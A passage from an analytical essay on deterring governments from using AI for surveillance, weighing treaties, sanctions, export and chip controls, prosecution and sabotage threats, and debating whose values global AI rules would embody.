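The more AI helps a ruler stay in power, the larger the penalty needed to deter him from using it. Suppose a ruler values his office at 100, and a breach has a 15 percent chance of being punished. If using AI to read everyone's messages raises his chance of keeping office from 80 to 85 percent, he gains 5, so the penalty must exceed 33. If it raises his chance from 60 to 90 percent, he gains 30, and the penalty must exceed 200. Even removing him from power would then be too small a penalty.

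The chance of a penalty also depends on the offender's power and allies. Only the UN Security Council can order every state to impose sanctions. The great power in the external case may hold a veto there, and the smaller government in the domestic case may have a protector with a veto. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which made breaches harder to detect and punish. If a protector cuts the chance of a penalty from 0.5 to 0.1, the penalty has to be 33 times the gain to deter a breach.

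Governments that could punish a breach often choose not to, because they would lose trade and goodwill. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a statistical analysis, notes that human-rights treaties carry few penalties and that states are unwilling to use even those.

### What treaties achieve without much punishment

A treaty might still change a government's conduct, because breaking it would be embarrassing or because citizens could demand that the government comply. Human-rights treaties are the closest precedent for a rule on domestic surveillance, and researchers have disagreed about their effects for more than 20 years.

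Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. But after she controlled for factors such as wealth, war and the level of democracy, countries that had ratified often had worse ratings than expected. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better ratings, although full democracies that ratified seemed to do better.

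Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying places little burden on a government and can relieve pressure for real change, because other governments reward ratification and rarely check compliance. She also allows for two less damning explanations. Abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that the ratings are misleading. Researchers base them mostly on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff have looked harder for abuse over the years and counted more acts as abuse. Amnesty did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, for example, although state agents had been making opponents disappear since the 1960s. A country could therefore get a worse rating even if its conduct stayed the same,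 or improved slowly after it ratified a treaty.

Fariss built a statistical model that lets the monitors' standard change from year to year. He anchored it with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers revise as new information appears. In the corrected data, human rights had improved, and ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better treatment. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) found a positive relationship for human-rights treaties more generally.

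The correction to the measurement seems well founded, but it does not account for which governments choose to ratify. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* points out that states are not randomly assigned to treaties, so governments that already meant to improve may be the ones that join. Fariss's measure also covers physical abuse but not censorship, so a government that replaced beatings with surveillance would appear to have improved.

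Simmons (2009) combined statistics with case studies in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* and found that ratifying human rights treaties improves governments' conduct on average. She thinks treaties work through domestic politics, where they can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers an argument in court, and give campaigners a promise to hold the government to. In Israel, a small rights group used the Convention against Torture to argue before the Supreme Court that interrogators could not use "moderate physical pressure".

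These effects depend on people being able to organise. Simmons found the largest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of the rights. In stable autocracies the treaties are "largely irrelevant", because citizens have strong reasons to campaign but no means to do so. She also expects a treaty to have less effect the more it threatens a government's hold on power. Women's and children's rights seldom threaten that hold, but a ban on searching for the government's critics would.

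Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, likewise warn that treaties may fail in the states that most need reform. The studies disagree about the average effect partly because they average over very different countries and partly because they use different methods. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* reports that large statistical studies mostly find little or no effect, whereas case studies of how activists use the treaties tend to be more positive. Activists tend to be most visible where they have some success, so case studies may well be too optimistic. Little in this research suggests that a treaty alone would change much under a secure regime like the one in the domestic case.

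The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from Steven Hoffman and colleagues, whose 2022 review covered 224 studies. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, Hoffman says his team searched about 24,000 records and that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for their results to be combined statistically. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

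For treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion from the treaty body, were the only design choice that showed promise. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency requirements made no detectable difference. That is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and meetings.

These results need some caution. The researchers scored each finding by its statistical strength, so a tiny effect in a large study can count as much as a big effect in a small one. Many of the human-rights studies probably also used the ratings that Fariss criticises. And governments may accept enforcement mainly when they already expect to comply, in which case adding penalties to a surveillance treaty would just mean that fewer governments join.

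Expulsion can also hurt the people a treaty protects. When the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 for invading Ukraine, Russians lost the right to bring complaints about new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights.

### Public censure

Censure is the easiest penalty to impose. A UN body or a group of governments publishes the evidence and condemns the offender, which may then lose prestige, investment or votes in elections to international bodies. Censure does very little harm to bystanders, although a government may punish the relatives of people who gave evidence.

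Censure is weak when the offender has allies. In October 2022, after the UN human rights office had reported possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, Western governments asked the Human Rights Council only to debate the report. The Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Censure probably works best on governments that depend on foreign approval, such as those seeking aid or membership of an international organisation. A great power that has trained the world's most capable model can usually find other governments to praise it.

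### Economic sanctions

Sanctions cut trade or finance to make a government change its policy. The standard database, which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott began in the 1980s, listed 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended it to 174 cases and again found that about a third succeeded, though the success rate depended heavily on the goal of the sanctions.

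Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through the 40 successes and accepted only five:

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

This cuts the success rate from about 35 percent to 4 percent. Elliott defended the original count, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions contributed to a good outcome, while Pape asked whether they could produce one by themselves. Pape's question is the better one for the external case, because nobody is likely to back sanctions with an invasion of a nuclear power. Against a small state, sanctions might well come with other pressure. *When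 Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that sanctions bring some meaningful change in about 40 percent of cases.

Counts like these may also understate deterrence, because a government that behaves well for fear of sanctions never appears in the database. Nobody knows how many such governments there are, and the number could be small.

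Pape thinks sanctions fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, and because modern states can find substitutes for what they can no longer buy. Unpopular rulers can also shift the hardship onto their opponents, which would be unusually easy for a government that already uses AI to find its critics.

Sanctions can do enormous harm to ordinary people. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (2025) associates unilateral sanctions with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 368,000 to 761,000. Death rates rose most among children under five, by roughly 9 percent. The paper's funder, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, has long criticised American sanctions, and countries under sanctions often have wars or economic crises that also kill people. Even a quarter of the estimated deaths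 would be a terrible harm to cause while trying to protect people from their own government.

Sanctions on individual officials avoid most of this harm. In March 2021 the European Union, the United States, Britain and Canada froze the assets of officials responsible for Xinjiang and banned them from travelling. China responded with sanctions on European politicians and researchers, and the European Parliament then refused to consider an investment agreement with China. Such sanctions can stop officials from retiring to the countries that impose them, but most of those sanctioned probably had no plans to do so.

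### Export controls on surveillance tools

Governments can require companies to obtain a licence before they sell surveillance technology abroad, and refuse it when the buyer is likely to misuse the product. The main international forum for this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, including Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology. Its members added phone-interception equipment, hacking software and internet-monitoring systems to the lists in 2012 and 2013. The arrangement is not binding, and each member decides for itself whom to license. Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia, which uses surveillance against its own critics, can block new entries.

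The EU's 2021 export regulation goes further because it can cover unlisted surveillance products. A national authority can require a licence even when the exporter does not know that the buyer may use the product for repression. The rule applies to products designed for "covert surveillance", a description that fits the message searches in the domestic case better than cameras on public streets.

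In October 2019 the United States punished 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs by adding them to its Entity List, which meant that suppliers of American technology needed a licence to sell to them. They included 20 public security bodies as well as Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime. Chinese police could clearly still get cameras, and Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. It might have grown faster without the listing, and other firms may have become more cautious.

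Export controls could have more effect on buyers outside China, since most recorded deals for surveillance AI had a seller from a country other than China. The sellers' governments would have to act together, and a buyer they refused could still turn to China. Controls do fairly little harm to bystanders if the rules are precise. The first Wassenaar text on hacking software was too broad, and security researchers feared that it would stop them from sharing information about flaws. Members narrowed it in 2017.

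### Controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. A country at the frontier of AI has to keep buying newer chips, so a cutoff is one of the few threats that could seriously worry the great power in the external case.

The current US chip export controls, though, are mainly meant to slow China's military and AI industry. They are not a penalty for breaking a rule, because China cannot get them lifted by treating its critics better. A threat deters only if compliance removes it. If the United States will withhold the chips, or sell them, whatever China does, China loses no chips by misbehaving.

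Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 percent of the proceeds. A licence could instead depend on inspections or on a promise about surveillance. But Washington would have to use its leverage to support an international rule, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

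Chip controls would do little in the domestic case. The government needs only about 70 chips to read the messages, and it could buy them second-hand or from smugglers. A ban would not switch off chips it already owned. Its universities and hospitals, which buy openly, would probably run short first. Long restrictions also give the target a reason to make its own chips, and the threat would no longer work once it could.

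### Withdrawing access to hosted models

A company can punish misuse of a model on its own servers by cutting off the customer, as OpenAI did to a user who asked for help with a system to track Uyghurs. Biometric Update describes programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic verify who is using their most advanced cyber capabilities and can revoke access. Banning a single account hardly affects other users, but a state can open new accounts through front companies.

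A government can also order a company to cut off access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the United States used its export-control powers to make Anthropic block foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

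*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. A reported way around the models' safeguards prompted the order; no foreign government had broken a rule. The episode is therefore good evidence that a state can withdraw access very quickly, but not that the threat of losing access changes how governments behave.

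Such a penalty can also hit many people it isn't meant to punish. Under the order, American customers lost access to the models along with any hostile foreign user, and Biometric Update reports doubts about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it. Better identity checks would limit the damage, but they would require companies to collect sensitive information about their users, including dissidents. A government that expects to be cut off also has good reason to avoid hosted models from the start.

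### Criminal liability

Prosecution has the advantage of targeting the person who gave the order. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some uses of powerful AI, such as large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda, should count as crimes against humanity.

The treaty behind the International Criminal Court defines crimes against humanity as acts such as murder, torture, unlawful imprisonment and persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. An official who used AI to choose thousands of critics for unlawful imprisonment could already be guilty. An official who only read the critics' messages probably would not be, because surveillance is not on the list. The court's members could add it by a two-thirds vote, but the change would bind only those that accepted it.

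The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 and did not arrest him, despite the court's warrant. But in March 2025 Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on another of the court's warrants and sent him to The Hague. He had left office in 2022, and his family had fallen out with his successor.

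A ruler who sees this may conclude that he must never leave office. Suppose the ruler who values his office at 100 also expects to go to prison if he loses it, and values avoiding prison at another 50. Surveillance that makes him 5 percentage points more likely to stay in power is then worth 7.5 to him instead of 5. The threat of prison has made the surveillance more attractive, unless prosecutors would spare him for giving it up. A ruler who has already tortured people is unlikely to expect to be spared. Fear of prison can also prolong a conflict, which harms everyone. Simmons cites Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri, who argue that zealous prosecutions in unstable countries reduce the chances of peace and eventually of justice.

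Courts can punish the suppliers of surveillance technology more easily than the rulers who buy it. In 2021 French judges charged executives of the technology company Amesys with complicity in torture, over its sale of internet-surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. An executive living in Paris has no army to prevent his arrest and gains only a sale, so even a modest chance of prison may deter him. However, the charges came ten years after Gaddafi's fall.

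### Threatened sabotage

All these penalties need a court, a licensing office or a willing coalition. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on rivals' self-interest instead. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Spies could corrupt a training run, hackers could attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort missiles could destroy the building. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already more or less in this position.

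The idea avoids the veto problem because no one has to vote. Rivals would also be defending themselves, so the chance that they impose the penalty could be much higher than 0.5.

But nuclear deterrence depends on an attack being visible to everyone, and nobody can tell exactly when a training run becomes a bid for dominance. Rivals that wait for proof may act too late, while those that act early may attack an ordinary commercial project and provoke a war between nuclear powers. Even without a war, an attack could harm bystanders, since the same data centres and power lines may serve banks and hospitals.

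The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. The attacks delayed both programmes but persuaded neither government to give up. A delay of a few months might matter more for AI, if a lead that short could be decisive.

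Threats of sabotage might therefore restrain the great power in the external case, though at considerable risk. They would not help the 50 million people in the domestic case, because no foreign government would risk a war over 70 chips used to read the messages of people in another country.

### Which penalties open-weight models blunt

Developers cannot withdraw access to open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without them. Export controls on software lose most of their effect for the same reason, though they can still stop a company from installing the system, training the police to use it or supplying updates.

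Chip controls are less effective once a government can download a model's parameters, because it then needs chips only to run the model. Sabotage is also less effective, because an attack on a data centre can interrupt training but cannot recover parameters that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Censure, sanctions and prosecution target governments and people, so they work the same way whatever model the police use. Open weights still weaken these penalties, because no company holds logs that could prove what the police asked the model to do. If that cuts the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of a penalty after detection stays at 0.5, the penalty needed to deter a breach rises from about seven times the gain to 20 times.

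## Whose values the rules would embody

Sanctions might make a government follow a rule, but they would not give anyone the right to make it. The seventh premise is that the rules rest on values that the people who must obey them have reason to accept. Sceptics deny this, and their argument usually has four steps:

1. Peoples differ about values.
2. A rule is legitimate only if those who must obey it can accept it.
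3. Nobody can name values that everyone accepts.
4. Global rules therefore impose some people's values on others.

Authoritarian governments find this argument convenient, but they did not invent it. European empires also claimed to bring universal values to the people they ruled, so people in former colonies have good reason to ask who chose the values now being called universal. *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, 2026), a survey by a security scholar at a Chinese state think tank, lists "ethical consensus versus cultural diversity" among the paradoxes that hold back rules on AI.

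### Do peoples differ as much as their governments claim?

Human-rights universalists hold that everyone has certain rights, whatever their country or culture. They usually start with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Its drafters included P. C. Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, who is credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings". But the UN then had only 58 members, and most Africans had no say because European powers ruled them. Better evidence for the universalist view is that newly independent states were among the main supporters of the UN convention against racial discrimination, which the Assembly adopted in 1965.

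The argument returned in the 1990s as a defence of "Asian values". In 1993 some Asian governments declared in Bangkok that human rights were universal but that national and regional differences had to be kept in mind. Leaders such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore argued that Asians put order and duty ahead of individual liberty. More than 100 Asian campaign groups also met in Bangkok that spring and issued their own declaration, rejecting the use of culture to excuse abuses.

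The economist Amartya Sen replied to the governments in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia holds about 60 percent of humanity and has no single set of values. The emperor Ashoka had edicts on religious tolerance carved in stone across India in the third century BC. The Mughal emperor Akbar defended freedom of religion in India in the 1590s, not long before the Inquisition had Giordano Bruno burned for heresy in Rome. Confucius, whom defenders of obedience like to cite, advised a follower to tell his prince the truth even if it caused offense. Sen thought the idea of a uniformly authoritarian Asia came mostly from governments and their spokesmen.

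Sen's evidence refutes the claim that liberty is foreign to Asia, which is all he needed it to do. But a few old texts can't show what people believe today, and anyone could collect a matching set of authoritarian ones. Countries still differ on blasphemy, on how far families may decide for their members, and on how much personal data the state should hold. The first step of the sceptical argument is therefore true, but people within every country also disagree on these questions.

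### Who has to accept a rule

The second step is false if it means that a rule binds only those who actually accept it, because a torturer could then escape the ban on torture by disagreeing with it. If it means that a rule binds only those who have good reason to accept it, a ruler's refusal does not show that the ruler is exempt.

Who "must obey" also matters. A treaty against searching messages to find critics would bind officials, who might reject it. But the surveillance programme binds 50 million people, and nobody asked for their consent either. A government that uses the sceptical argument against foreigners has to explain why its critics cannot use the same argument against it.

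A sceptic can answer that this only shows the government to be illegitimate, which does not give foreigners the right to make rules for the country. That is a fair objection to rule by outsiders, but it is weaker against a rule that only protects people from their rulers, because such a rule leaves those people free to live by any values they like.

The third step moves too quickly from values to rules. People can agree on a rule for different moral or religious reasons, which the American philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". A Muslim might oppose spying on neighbours because the Quran forbids it, a liberal because it violates personal freedom, and a Confucian because a ruler needs honest criticism. But this method can produce rules too vague to settle a case, as happened with "fairness" and "transparency" in the ethics guidelines.

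### Rawls's decent peoples

Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for citizens of a liberal democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked which rules liberal countries could fairly expect others to follow, and concluded that they should tolerate some undemocratic countries.

He called such countries "decent" peoples and imagined one, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. It doesn't attack its neighbours, and it protects a short list of human rights, including life, freedom from slavery, personal property, equal treatment under the law and enough liberty of conscience for other religions to survive. It has no one-person, one-vote elections, but the government consults representatives of every group. People can object to its decisions, and officials and judges owe them a serious answer.

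This standard is a good test of AI rules because a rule that Kazanistan could accept does not simply impose liberal democracy. A treaty that required free elections would fail the test. So might a detailed right to privacy, which is not on Rawls's list. But Kazanistan could accept a rule against using AI to find and punish peaceful critics, because its system of consultation cannot work if people are afraid to object. A society whose government punishes peaceful critics is not decent in Rawls's sense, whatever its religion or traditions.

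Many philosophers think Rawls was too generous to nonliberal societies. In his thought experiment, representatives of whole peoples agree on the rules, so a woman or a religious minority in Kazanistan, his imagined example, has no separate voice. He also never showed that a country like Kazanistan exists. These objections are reasons to ask for more than Rawls did, but they don't undermine the rule against punishing critics, which is justified even under his lenient test.

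### Gabriel's three ways to choose principles for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied similar ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* in 2020. He asked which values developers should build into AI systems, but his answer is also useful for treaties. He argued that the task is to find principles that people with different moralities could endorse as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and impose it. He considered three ways of finding such principles.

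The first is to look for an existing overlap in values. Human rights are his leading candidate, though he recognises doubts about how widely they are accepted. The second is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be either the police chief or the critic would probably want protection for the critic, because prison would harm the critic far more than restraint would harm the chief. But a person who cares about order above all else could still accept the risk of prison, and the method assumes that everyone's interests count equally, which kings and caste elites have denied.

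The third way is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure. This treats people as the judges of their own values, but the result depends on who votes and how.

Suppose three equal groups of countries rank three priorities for an AI treaty:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Rights | Development | Self-government |
| Group B | Development | Self-government | Rights |
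| Group C | Self-government | Rights | Development |

Two of the three groups prefer rights to development, two prefer development to self-government, and two prefer self-government to rights. If the chair puts rights against development first, rights wins but then loses to self-government. If the chair starts with development against self-government, development wins but then loses to rights. Each priority can win under some voting order, so the chair in effect chooses the result.

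### Four programmes for AI

The invented rankings reflect real priorities. European institutions put rights first, China prioritizes both sovereignty and development, the United States wants national self-government and open markets, and many people in former colonies want access to the technology and redress for past and present exploitation.

The principles of the Council of Europe's convention on AI include human dignity, individual autonomy, equality and privacy. The EU's AI Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, though as a single-market law it is meant to encourage trade and innovation too. This rights-based approach provides the clearest grounds for opposing a government that spies on its critics, although European governments kept security exemptions for themselves.

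In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse considers the EU more serious about rights than the United States or China, but notes that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. He thinks good regulation requires commitment to rights, control over the technology and the ability to enforce rules, and that no major power has all three.

European rules can also do harm when other governments copy them. Diya (2024), in *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance*, cites research that 13 countries used a German law on illegal online content as a template for censorship. The EU's AI Act forbids systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions. Diya warns that a government without independent regulators could use such a clause to ban a chatbot that criticised it. Countries that copy the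 wording may lack the courts that guard against such misuse in Europe.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes technological monopolies, exclusive groups and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. It also calls for developing countries to have more say, and supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. A poor country that cannot buy advanced chips could reasonably find this more attractive than European advice about rights.

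The initiative includes democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, and it opposes discrimination by ethnicity or belief. If China applied the discrimination clause at home, it would have to dismantle the police platform that tracks Uyghurs. On personal information, the initiative opposes only "illegal collection and use", which gives little protection where the government writes the law. It also calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so each government could interpret the common values as it liked.

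China now has an organisation for this programme, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents it as an answer to the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Guterres attended and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Iran, Sudan, Vietnam and five other countries signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by the time China became the first to ratify the agreement in November, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*.

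No G7 or EU country was among WAICO's 29 original members, The Business Times' *Waico* notes. Its founders do include democracies such as Brazil, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the agreement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but does not mention privacy or free expression. Members may well get useful training and technology from WAICO, but its announced aims include nothing that would discourage a government from spying on its critics.

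The American programme starts from the idea that people should answer to governments they elect, and companies to their customers, rather than to an international bureaucracy. In 2025 the United States told the UN's disarmament committee that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". But at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it joined 87 other countries in endorsing a non-binding declaration on sharing AI's benefits fairly, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

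The argument from self-government is strong for democracies, but for people under a dictatorship it protects only their ruler's independence from foreigners. American policy also promotes American values abroad by other means. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios urged countries to build "real AI sovereignty" on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* says that an executive order on AI exports aims to get American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. A country that rejects global rules and then buys all its models from one foreign supplier will still import someone else's values.

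Supporters of the fourth programme think the other three leave out most of the world. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that AI can repeat colonial patterns, with poorer countries supplying cheap labour and data while others keep the profits. They give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. They want people affected by AI to help decide what developers build, not just comment on it afterwards.

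Broken promises have deepened the distrust. Diya recalls that rich countries bought up most of the early supply of Covid vaccines and for years provided less than the $100 billion a year in climate finance they had promised. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, add that automation could take away the cheap-labour advantage on which many poor countries built their exports.

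People can have both access to AI and protection from governments. Abungu and colleagues count enduring authoritarian rule among the dangers of advanced AI for the Global South, alongside poverty, war, manipulation and the further subordination of its cultures. A ruler can still exploit resentment of colonialism by calling any criticism of his police colonial. The test is whether the regulation he opposes would benefit the people who suffered under colonialism or only those who now govern them.

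The four programmes overlap more than their supporters admit. None defends AI-run attacks on other countries' hospitals or elections, and all at least claim to want safe systems. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that governments had begun to agree that AI's risks need to be managed, after developing countries had resisted the subject in earlier talks. Rules on using AI against other countries therefore have a fair basis. Governments disagree about rules on using AI at home, but it is less clear that their people do.

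### Does a government speak for its people?

If the Chinese public supports surveillance, a global rule against it could look like foreign interference with their choice. The best-known evidence for such support comes from Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, who surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users about social credit systems in 2018. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, published in 2019, reports that about 80 percent approved of the systems, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved. Approval was higher among older, richer and better-educated respondents.

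Risse describes "social credit" as a collection of local experiments, rules for companies and national blacklists for particular offences. There is no single national score calculated by AI. Many of Kostka's respondents may have been thinking of private schemes such as Sesame Credit, which offered users rewards such as deposit-free rentals. Over 80 percent said they used a commercial scheme, and only 7 percent knew that they were part of one run by a local government. The respondents were volunteers who answered online, so the sample left out people without internet access.

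Support also depends on what people know. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested this on Chinese university students in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). Students who read that the systems could be used for political repression supported them significantly less. Reading that the systems kept social order did not increase support, probably because students had already heard this from state media.

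Diya cites a poll by a Beijing newspaper's think tank that gave almost the opposite impression from Kostka's survey. Nearly 80 percent of respondents opposed automatic facial recognition in the city's commercial areas. The two results are compatible, because someone can want the state to punish fraudsters and still dislike having a shopping centre scan their face. Neither survey measured support for police using AI to find the government's critics.

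Fear could also have affected the answers. Researchers use list experiments to measure how common an opinion is without learning who holds it. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.6 suggests that 60 percent support the Party.

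Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When they asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Party. In the list experiments, support fell to between 50 and 70 percent. An earlier study by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found a gap of about 25 percentage points.

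These estimates are rough. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question to all 2,000. People may also count less carefully when the list is longer, which would understate support for whatever is being measured. Timothy Frye and colleagues found signs of this in Russia, where their list experiments put support for Vladimir Putin 10 to 20 points lower than polls did. Tests on subjects people had no reason to lie about suggested that the method caused much of the gap.

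The Chinese results are consistent with a wide range of support for the Party, but even the lowest estimate is about half the population. It would therefore be wrong to assume that most Chinese people secretly agree with Western liberals. However, people who support the government don't necessarily support everything it does, and its claims about the public's values can't be taken at face value, because it jails people who dispute them.

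A majority also cannot consent on behalf of the people a programme targets, and its approval does not make persecuting them fair. If 99 percent of the population in the domestic case truly approved of the surveillance, the other 1 percent would still be 500,000 people. The right to criticise a government is mostly useful to people the majority disagrees with. Surveys can still show whether a rule would be popular, and a rule that most people hated would be hard to sustain.

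### Who should have a vote

An institution that makes rules on AI needs a way to decide whose views count. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. This protects small countries, which have often been the victims of large ones. But it also gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much voting power as India, with over 1.4 billion. States with roughly 8 percent of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority.

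Allocating votes by population would seem fairer to people, but authoritarian governments would gain voting power if governments cast those votes. The figures below use the same two regime classifications as before.

| | Share of states | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies, by V-Dem's count | 51 percent | 74 percent |
| Not Free, by Freedom House's rating | 30 percent | 40 percent |

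If countries' votes were weighted by population, China's government would cast about 17 percent of them, including votes on behalf of the Uyghurs it has detained. People could instead elect a world parliament directly, but in a dictatorship those elections would be no freer than national ones.

Expert bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel, are better at answering factual questions than at making value judgments. Experts can test whether a model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, but they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each arrest. Even if 40 experts agree on this, their agreement may only reflect similar educations.

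Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people chosen by lottery, give them evidence and time, and ask for recommendations. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis had about 100 members, chosen to reflect the world's population. An assembly on AI could include people whom no government or campaign group would have picked. But a country of 50 million has about 0.6 percent of the world's population, so a random group of 100 would have a 54 percent chance of including nobody from it. Any of its citizens who did take part might not dare to criticise their government in front of others. An assembly of 1,000 would have about six people from the country, but that many members would find it hard to deliberate as one group.

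Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane offered a way to judge such bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* in 2006. They thought state consent was too weak a standard, since many governments don't represent their people, and global democracy too demanding, since nobody knows how to organise it. In their view an institution has the right to rule if it meets several conditions:

- It does not take part in serious violations of the most basic human rights.
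- It does more good than any realistic alternative.
- It keeps to its own procedures and goals.
- Democratic states continue to consent to it.
- It gives outsiders enough information to challenge both its conduct and its aims, and it can change in response.

Under the fourth condition, an institution does not need a dictator's approval, because democratic governments can speak for their people, at least roughly, and other governments' consent carries less moral weight. A sceptic will object that this lets mostly rich countries decide for everyone, and it also reopens the dispute over whether India counts as a democracy. Buchanan and Keohane's last condition is a partial answer, because campaigners and exiles from countries whose governments do not represent them could still challenge the institution.

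By this standard, a body that tested frontier models and published its methods could earn legitimacy fairly quickly, even without elections, if democracies on several continents consented to it. A body with the power to punish governments for their treatment of critics would need much more scrutiny. WAICO has Brazil's consent and promises wide participation, but nobody can yet say whether it will let outsiders challenge it.

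### Values inside the models

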